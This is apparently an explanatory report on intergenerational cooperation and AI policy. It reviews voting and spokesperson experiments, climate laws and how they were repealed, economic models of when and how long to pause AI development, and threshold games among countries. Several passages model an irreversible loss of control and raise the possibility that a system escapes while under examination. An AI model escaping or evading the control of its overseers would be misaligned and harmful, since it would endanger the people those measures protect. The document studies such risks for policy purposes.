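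The rule worked only when it covered everyone. In another condition, the vote bound three players and left the other two free to take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate many longer games. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% did when it bound three of the five players. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol. It also resembles an AI agreement that leaves out one or two capable developers.

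The players in that experiment knew exactly how much they could safely take. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated it with some groups who knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Voting still kept the pools full much more often than individual decisions did. That is encouraging for dangers with an uncertain threshold, although AI researchers cannot give even a range with that much confidence.

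Voting protects later generations only if most voters care about them, since a selfish majority would vote to take everything. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) therefore gave future people a spokesperson. Groups of three Japanese students had ten minutes to choose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. If a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. In some groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member's own payment still depended on the group's choice.

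Of the groups with a spokesperson, 60% (21 of 35) chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% (7 of 25) of those without one. The other two members also seem to have changed their minds, since about 54% of them finally favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a spokesperson. The spokesperson made little difference when all three members scored as prosocial on a questionnaire, meaning they generally cared about other people's results. Among groups with at least one less generous member, 13 of 21 with a spokesperson chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the 9 without one.

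This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The 60 groups formed only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their decisions were not independent. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that students could see the "future generation" in the waiting room and may have tried to please the professors running the session.

### What small-stakes games cannot show

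The American participants in the pool experiment could win at most one dollar beyond their fee, and a sustainable choice cost each Japanese student about 300 yen. Hauser and colleagues point out that people behave about as generously in similar games with ten times the stakes. Even those stakes are very small, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether a government would give up a large share of national income, or a company its lead over a rival, for people it will never meet.

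*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026), a working paper that reviews 165 studies, lists further gaps between games and climate policy. Most players start with no history, while countries start from decades of inadequate cooperation and mutual suspicion. Players usually cooperate by handing over tokens, but cutting emissions mostly means refraining from something useful. Players also know the rules and payoffs, and typically face a single catastrophe at a known threshold. Two of the studies compared what people did in a game with how much they gave towards real carbon credits, and found that the game may be a poor guide. More than half of the studies used only students.

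These games can show that one rule works better than another when everything else stays the same, but not whether anyone would adopt the better rule, because the experimenter imposes it and no player can lobby against it, break it or repeal it. Even in the pool experiment, where voting succeeded, each vote bound only one generation, so a single greedy majority could have emptied the pool for everyone who followed.

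### Binding the next government

A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best when people make it but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose each generation gives its own welfare a weight of 1 and that of every later generation a weight of 0.6. A sacrifice of 10 by the second generation would bring the third a gain of 12. The first generation approves, since

−0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 1.2.

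The second generation refuses when its turn comes, because it counts its own loss in full:

−10 + 0.6 × 12 = −2.8.

The two generations have exactly the same values, but the first would like to restrict the second's choices. This conflict arises when people care much less about the next generation than about their own but hardly distinguish between later generations, as many people seem to do. It does not arise if δ is constant.

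The same problem can occur within a few years. A government may promise a high future carbon price to persuade companies to build clean power stations. Once the companies have built them, the government can please voters by cancelling the price. Companies that foresee this will not build the power stations.

Legislatures can generally repeal what their predecessors passed, so a law can only make a change of policy slower, more visible or more embarrassing. The UK Climate Change Act of 2008, which the House of Commons approved by 463 votes to 3, does this through carbon budgets that each limit the country's emissions for five years. Parliament sets each budget about 12 years before the period begins, often two or three elections ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level and reports on progress every year, and ministers have to reply. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court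 ruled that the government's plans for meeting the budgets did not satisfy the Act, and ministers had to write new ones.

Britain met its first three budgets, and its emissions are now roughly half their 1990 level. The Act was not the only cause, since power companies had begun to replace coal with gas in the 1990s, and a recession and a pandemic made the budgets easier to meet. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser studied the effect of climate laws more generally, in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They estimated that each new law lowered emissions per unit of economic output by about 0.8% in its first three years and 1.8% after that. The effect of one law is therefore small, but countries have passed many.

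In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a 2019 climate law violated the freedom of the young people who had brought the case. The law limited annual emissions up to 2030 but did too little to regulate emissions after that. On one estimate, the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onward, and the law would have left less than 1 billion for the years after 2030. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the cuts needed after 2030 would have severely restricted their lives. Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and moving the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

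The judges based this protection on the rights of people already alive. They said people not yet born have no rights that anyone can enforce in court today, although the state has a general duty to consider them. A similar argument about AI would therefore need living complainants who could show that present decisions endangered their own later freedom.

Wales has an official whose job resembles that of the spokesperson in the Japanese experiment. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider long-term well-being and created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review their decisions and make recommendations but cannot block anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled the project against the advice of a public inquiry. The First Minister cited both the cost and the damage to the environment, so Howe's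 influence on the decision is hard to measure.

The Declaration on Future Generations, which the members of the United Nations adopted in September 2024, is the broadest commitment and also the least binding. Members promise to take the interests of later generations into account, but the declaration creates no legal duties or penalties. Its main practical use may be to give campaigners and officials something to cite when a government ignores that promise.

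### Repeal and weakening

Institutions that represent future generations have often lost their powers once they became inconvenient. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the right to comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion. It appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006 and later abolished the post. Hungary elected a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the office to a deputy position under a general ombudsman in 2012.

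Governments have also loosened the climate laws themselves. Under Germany's original law, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit had to propose immediate cuts. Since 2024 the government has had to act only if forecasts two years in a row show total emissions to 2030 exceeding the limit for that period. In 2019 New Zealand passed a law modelled on Britain's, but in 2025 its government decided to weaken the 2050 methane target from a cut of 24–47% to one of 14–24%. In October 2025 Britain's Conservative Party, whose MPs had overwhelmingly supported the Climate Change Act, promised to repeal it.

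Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. Emissions from the main electricity grid had been falling but rose in the year after the repeal.

If one government abandons climate policy, a later one can resume it and make up for some of the lost time. But a law restraining AI development could hold for ten years and still fail to prevent a catastrophe if a new government then repealed it and a developer built a system that escaped control. Legislators who expect their restrictions to last only one or two elections would need to use that time for safety research and defences that would still work after a repeal.

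## Models of when and how long to slow AI development

Each month of delay in AI development gives safety researchers another month to make the next systems less dangerous. But during that month, people die of diseases that a more capable AI might have cured, customers wait longer for better services, a rival may catch up, and the systems already in use may cause more harm. Researchers who have modeled this trade-off reach very different conclusions about when and how long to slow development, mainly because they disagree about whose losses count and how much a month of research improves safety.

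### How long living people should wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how soon people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is also dangerous for them. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

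His simplest calculation allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

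which is true for any x below 97%. This extraordinary tolerance comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can be better than either choice if safety research lowers the risk over time. Suppose the risk is p today and falls by a fixed proportion every year, while people go on dying at the present rate. The wait that gives living people the most expected years is

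t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. The table gives the best wait in years.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
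|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long delays to AI development make sense only when the danger is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Fast research makes a long delay unnecessary, while very slow research achieves too little to make up for the deaths that occur during the delay.

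Even the best launch date can leave a large risk. Each living person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only while research lowers the risk by roughly two percentage points a year. If research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started.

Discounting makes the distant years of a very long life count for less, which usually lengthens the wait. With a 3% discount rate, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year warrants a wait of 11.3 years instead of 9.4. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Bostrom also allows for people who care less about an extra ten years when they already expect to live for centuries, which makes them somewhat more cautious. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between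 doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

### A pause at the end

The formula assumes that safety research progresses at a steady rate and that developers could launch today. In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time until AGI first exists from a deliberate pause before its developers deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help them. This burst might last weeks or months, and about a year of fairly fast progress might follow before the easy problems run out.

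In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of them, people would also gain from reaching AGI sooner, because the productive period would start earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He then adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail four tests in five and soon look dangerous. Systems with risks of 10% and 20% would both pass most of the time, so developers could not easily tell them apart. With these tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to launch on a fixed date.

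Bostrom says none of this amounts to a policy recommendation, because real pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. It may also push AI development into secret military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months, so the pause would be short.

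### People the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to almost every part of this approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, he notes that Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. The new calculation gives no weight to those people's welfare.

Including future generations makes the best wait much longer. Bostrom mentions an earlier model by Damon Binder, which weighs the danger of launching against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting about 38 years then gives humanity the best chance of survival, with the launch risk below 1%. When only living people were counted, the best wait was 9.4 years and the remaining launch risk was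 19%.

A much smaller concern for the future could also justify a longer wait. One reader of the paper suggested assuming that living people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the same example, they could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Häggström also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He expects most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want AI delayed for her grandchildren's sake while they may want it sooner for hers. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives who are already alive.

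Another problem is that life expectancy is an average. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity that dies in the launch. By the same arithmetic, killing 97% of people would be worthwhile if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that exchange. Readers also objected that a few powerful people might control the AI and its medicines, and that some outcomes could be worse than death. Bostrom's discussion of fairness favours a shorter wait because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time left, but this argument works only if the benefits reach them.

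Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Calculating what would be good for people does not settle who may take the risk on their behalf.

The paper presents the person-affecting view as one perspective among several and leaves the others for future work. In replies to readers, Bostrom said he does not endorse it as a complete view but thinks it could be part of a more complex one, like a party in a parliament. He also thinks that governments in practice heavily favour living citizens over people in the distant future. These are reasonable grounds for doing the calculation, but they only weakly support using it to choose a launch date, because a 10% sacrifice for later generations is enough to double the wait.

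### How much risk growth is worth

Economists have asked a similar question about income. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it, then stops and keeps the gains.

Using the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption and exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death. This is worthwhile until people value life at ten times what they consume, when the expected loss (1% of ten times consumption) equals the 10% gain. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* puts the current ratio at about six. How quickly it reaches ten depends on η, the term in the Ramsey rule for how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer.

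If η is 1, the figure reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. A 1% yearly risk over 40 years gives a one-in-three chance of extinction. According to Markus Academy (2023), which summarises a talk by Jones, a 55-fold increase is about how much the world has grown in the last 2,000 years.

The answer is very different if η is 2, because well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become. Society would stop using the AI after about four and a half years, when consumption had risen by 57% and total risk had reached about 4%. Jones does not claim to know the right value of η and mainly wants to show how much the answer depends on it.

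People accept large risks again if AI also lengthens their lives. In later slides about a single gamble, Jones (2025) calculates that people would accept a risk of at most 2% when η is 2 or 3 and AI only makes them richer. If AI also halves death rates, they would accept a 25% risk even when η is 3. They gain little from further consumption but a great deal from more years to enjoy what they have, and in the model dying because of AI is as bad as dying of cancer. Both Jones and Bostrom get their highest risk tolerances by assuming that AI will let people live much longer.

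### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what it would be worth paying to lower the risk. U.S. policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of national income. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a death risk of about 0.3%.

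But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and money may not remove it. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reduces the model to a short rule:

best spending per person = risk × $10 million × effectiveness,

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is 0.1, the best amount is $10,000. If effectiveness is 0.01, it is $1,000. In the baseline version of Jones's full model, the answer is about 16% of income. Jones finds that at least 1% is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. No one knows which effectiveness figure is right, because researchers have never measured how far safety spending lowers the chance of extinction.

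Lashkari praises the paper for taking on an important problem with little data, but he questions several of its assumptions. The $10 million figure comes from small risks to separate people, and he asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The danger and the remedies are also less certain with AI than they were in a pandemic, where it was fairly clear what caused the deaths and what the countermeasures cost. He also points to possible biases in the expert surveys behind estimates of the risk. A planner who distrusts such estimates may prefer to plan for the worst plausible probability, an approach the model does not use.

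He adds that Jones analyses a single decision, whereas people would learn more about the danger while using the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Safety spending is also hard to choose separately from the speed of AI development, since many safety measures would slow development.

### Four ways to slow companies down

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes four ways for the US government to slow US AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, drafted the proposals within about a week of the open letter by AI company employees and call them tentative.

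| Option | Example | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That nobody is improving a model |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to safety research | How companies use their computing power |
| Older models for research | Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do the research |
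| Maximum risk | Each company may create an existential risk of less than 1% a month | How dangerous each company's work is |

The options become harder to carry out further down the table. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a simple pause and moving to the harder options as the government builds expertise, though they would use only one of the two middle options. Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. Inspectors would then not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because companies would have little reason to hide work on stronger models in research they had to publish.

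They think a well-run limit on risk would be best, because it would let companies find the cheapest way of being safe and advance when they could show that doing so was safe. But risk assessments are subjective, so a careless or malicious government could misuse this option more easily than the others. They also expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China, because the American models its companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

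### Two kinds of hazard

Gan tests versions of these rules in a model of a single developer. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research on stronger AI and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

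The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control. Its hazard each month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up while the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on the size of the advance, not how long it takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to S halves them. If the total hazard over a period is H, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

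An example with invented numbers shows why this distinction matters. Suppose an advance carries a total step hazard of 0.12, and the models in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If the advance takes 12 months, the combined hazard is 0.24 and the probability of catastrophe is 21%. If it takes 24 months, the combined hazard is 0.36 and the probability is 30%. The slowdown therefore reduces the probability of catastrophe only if the extra research lowers the hazard by more than the 0.12 that the extra months add.

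For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is

knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − state hazard of the present model.

At the start of Gan's scenario, the gain is large, at 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. From about month 16 of a full-speed development path, it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### When two promises conflict

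A government might promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling without delaying AI long enough for a rival to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies, and no stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months. The scenario represents the rival only by this time limit. A companion paper studies agreements between countries.

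Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Even if the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the work would need at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months under the two promises, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. No plan could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the work would need at least 34.4 months.

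Fitting the safety research into 30 months is not enough, because the developer also has to build the stronger models in that time. Gan proposes that the developer first spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, without advancing its models. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then do the original model development with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. It follows its original path exactly one year late and uses the other 87.5% for more safety research.

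This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed case. Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of those services over five years, because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce customers' losses from the promises. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value. Gan does not know whether any plan would work between 57% and 69%.

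The ceiling gives little protection by itself. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would result in a 77% probability of catastrophe. The probability under the plan is 8% because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

All these figures, including the 18-month full-speed period, its 75% probability of catastrophe and the one-year limit on delay, rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. The project also judged that a strict safety regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and works backward to find how productive safety research would have to be. Gan acknowledges that others put the danger much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Using a lower figure would reduce the probabilities of catastrophe but would not change the productivity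 needed to keep both promises, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

### An early pause or a late one

Gan also adjusted several rules so that each used the same year of delay and compared them under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Effect on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 percentage points lower |
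| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Older models for research | From 12 points higher to 36 lower |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | From 24 points higher to 74 lower |

The first two rules move computing power into safety research early and lowered the risk in every case. The other two do much of their slowing near the end, when powerful models are already running and each extra month is dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, even the minimum shares would raise the probability by 5.4 points, and the rule on older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

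These results conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning. If the developer moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the beginning remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. A later pause is clearly better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early is useless for the strongest models. The best time to start is then month 9, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

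The two models differ on when a system is dangerous. Bostrom assumes the catastrophe happens at launch, if at all, so researchers can safely study a finished system before then. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it runs, and a late pause prolongs the most dangerous period. Bostrom's plan is therefore more attractive if developers can reliably contain a system while they examine it, and if early safety work is of little use for later systems. If a system could escape while being examined, the safest time to pause would be before anyone had built it.

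## Why countries free-ride, and when a threshold makes them cooperate

There is no world government to force countries to share the cost of preventing a global catastrophe, so an agreement between them lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. Economists have worked out when countries are likely to stay, and experimenters have tested some of their conclusions on groups of students playing games for real money.

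### The free rider's arithmetic

Suppose two countries share a pollution problem. Each can make a cut in pollution that costs it 6 and benefits both countries by 4 each. The table shows what one country ends up with.

| Own choice | If the other country cuts | If the other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 2 | −2 |
| Do not cut | 4 | 0 |

Refusing is better by 2 in either case, because a country gives up 6 to make its cut but receives only half of the 8 that the cut produces. Both countries therefore refuse and get nothing, although each would get 2 if both cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the AI race that act65 describes.

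Within a country, a court could solve the problem by imposing a penalty of more than 2 for refusing. But the International Court of Justice cannot make a state defend itself in court or accept a punishment, as a study of environmental treaties by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) points out. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, and it is stable only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

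### Small treaties and shallow ones

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties. In both, a treaty achieves little more than countries would achieve without one if many of them share the resource. FAO works through an example with ten identical countries. If a country cuts its pollution by q units and all ten together cut theirs by Q, the country's net benefit is

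10Q − 0.125q².

Every unit cut is worth 10 to each country, but each further unit costs more to cut than the one before. A country acting alone stops at 40 units, where the next unit would cost it as much as it would gain from that unit. Treaty members cut more because they also count the benefit to one another.

| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit per member | Net benefit per outsider | Total for all ten |
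|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country outside a two-member treaty gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, so it may as well join. Once the treaty has three members, an outsider gets 6,200 by staying out and only 5,600 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. A treaty of all ten countries would not last, because the first to leave would get 32,600 instead of 20,000.

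Members could try to hold a larger treaty together by threatening to stop their own cuts if anyone leaves. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why this threat often isn't credible. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 10 and brings 5 to every country. If all ten cut, each gets 10 × 5 − 10 = 40. If one leaves, the other nine each get 35 if they keep cutting and nothing if they all stop. They will therefore keep cutting, and the country that left will get 45 instead of 40.

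Now suppose each country's cut brings only 1.1 to every country. If all ten cut, each nets 1. If one leaves, the other nine would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. This threat keeps all ten in the treaty, but only because they have so little to gain from it. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes Barrett's result by describing environmental agreements as "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

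The result holds even if states always keep the agreements they sign, because no state has to sign one. Barrett's model treats all countries as identical, but real countries differ. A country that expects severe damage from pollution may cut its own emissions a lot, whatever the others do.

### How a threshold changes the game

In the two-country example, each cut did the same amount of good. Suppose instead that each country will also lose 10 in a catastrophe unless both cut.

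| Own choice | If the other country cuts | If the other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 2 | −12 |
| Do not cut | −6 | −10 |

The game now resembles the stag hunt in act65's climate example, a coordination game in which each country does best to match the other's choice. The countries don't need a court to enforce an agreement, because neither gains by breaking one that the other keeps. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* applies this idea to climate negotiations.

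A threshold makes countries cooperate only if they know roughly where it is. Suppose they don't know how many cuts will prevent the catastrophe, and a country's own cut lowers the chance of it by 10 percentage points. This saves the country an expected loss of 1, which is less than the 2 it gives up by cutting, so it refuses, and the problem is a prisoner's dilemma again. With these numbers, cutting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than 20 points.

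### Six players and a target of 120 euros

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would reach a target they knew exactly. As in the later experiment on delayed rewards, each group had six players with €40 each, and ten rounds to raise €120. Each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 a round into the common fund. If the fund reached the target, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

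A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of keeping all €40, worth €4, €20 or €36 on average.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Fair share, target reached | Nothing paid, target missed | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
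| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players were right not to contribute when the risk was 10%. Half the groups failed at a 90% risk, even though success was then worth five times as much as failure. Each player had a reason to hold back and hope the others would make up the difference. If the other five paid €24 each, the sixth could pay nothing and keep €40.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that many groups missed the target by a small margin, the worst possible result. Members of a group that stopped at €118 would have kept about €2 each on average, half of what they would have kept if nobody had paid anything. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) finds in a mathematical model that being able to contribute over several rounds helps groups most when the risk is intermediate.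 If the risk is low, nobody contributes, whether or not they have several rounds.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) examined uncertainty about a catastrophe's damage and about the threshold for preventing it. Players who did not know how much damage the catastrophe would do cooperated about as well as those who did. They could plan on the average loss, and they still knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to prevent it. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know that amount.

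Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to stop people cooperating. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. To reach a threshold of 150 with equal contributions, each student had to buy all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones.

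An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it therefore pays when

15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8.

The theory predicts that groups can cooperate if the range is narrower than about 16 chips and will fail if it is wider.

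| Threshold | Width of the range | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The change between a range of 10 and a range of 20 is sharp. Even with the widest range, each student would have finished with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, compared with €20 if everyone had bought only the cheap ones. But a student who did not buy ten expensive chips saved €9.50 and raised the risk by only ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50. So although the students could see that cooperation was best for the group, they had good reason not to trust each other to cooperate.

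Climate thresholds are much less certain than that. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the danger level for the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric CO2. They suggest that better early warnings could change how countries behave, but only if the warnings reduce the uncertainty enough. Warnings can also be false, or come when little time is left.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested such warnings in a game much like Milinski's, with ten groups of six in each condition. Nine of the ten groups paid in $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but only three did when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Other groups started with the same wide range, then learned halfway through that it had narrowed. Four of the ten groups told that the threshold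 lay between $84 and $156 paid in $120, as did seven of the ten told that it lay between $108 and $132.

The difference between three successes and seven could be chance with so few groups, but the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Even so, only two of the ten groups given that warning paid in the $132 that would have made them completely safe, or $22 per player.

### When nobody knows the deadline

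Uncertainty about time has a different effect. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the game with a 90% risk and a known target of 120 units, but told some groups that it could end early or late. In one condition, the game lasted exactly ten rounds. In another, it had a one-third chance of ending after round eight and after each later round. In the most uncertain condition, it had a one-fifth chance of ending after round six and after each later round. The average length was ten rounds in all three.

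A group that paced itself to reach the target in round ten would have been too late 56% of the time in the moderately uncertain condition and 59% of the time in the most uncertain one. Players seem to have understood this, because they paid more in the early rounds. The groups that reached the target under uncertainty did so by round eight on average.

| When the game could end | Groups that succeeded | Players in those groups who paid exactly a fair share |
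|---|---|---|
| After round 10 | 8 of 12 | 21 of 48 |
| From round 8 onward | 9 of 14 | 17 of 54 |
| From round 6 onward | 7 of 15 | 8 of 42 |

Fewer groups succeeded in the most uncertain condition, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that the differences in success could easily be due to chance. Under uncertainty, more players also paid well above or below a fair share. In the successful groups, players tended to give more after the others had given more, and less after the others had given less.

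An uncertain deadline probably did less damage than an uncertain threshold because the players still knew how much they needed. Each early contribution brought them closer to a fixed target, whenever the deadline came. Governments facing a real catastrophe may know neither the amount nor the date.

### Trade terms in the Montreal Protocol

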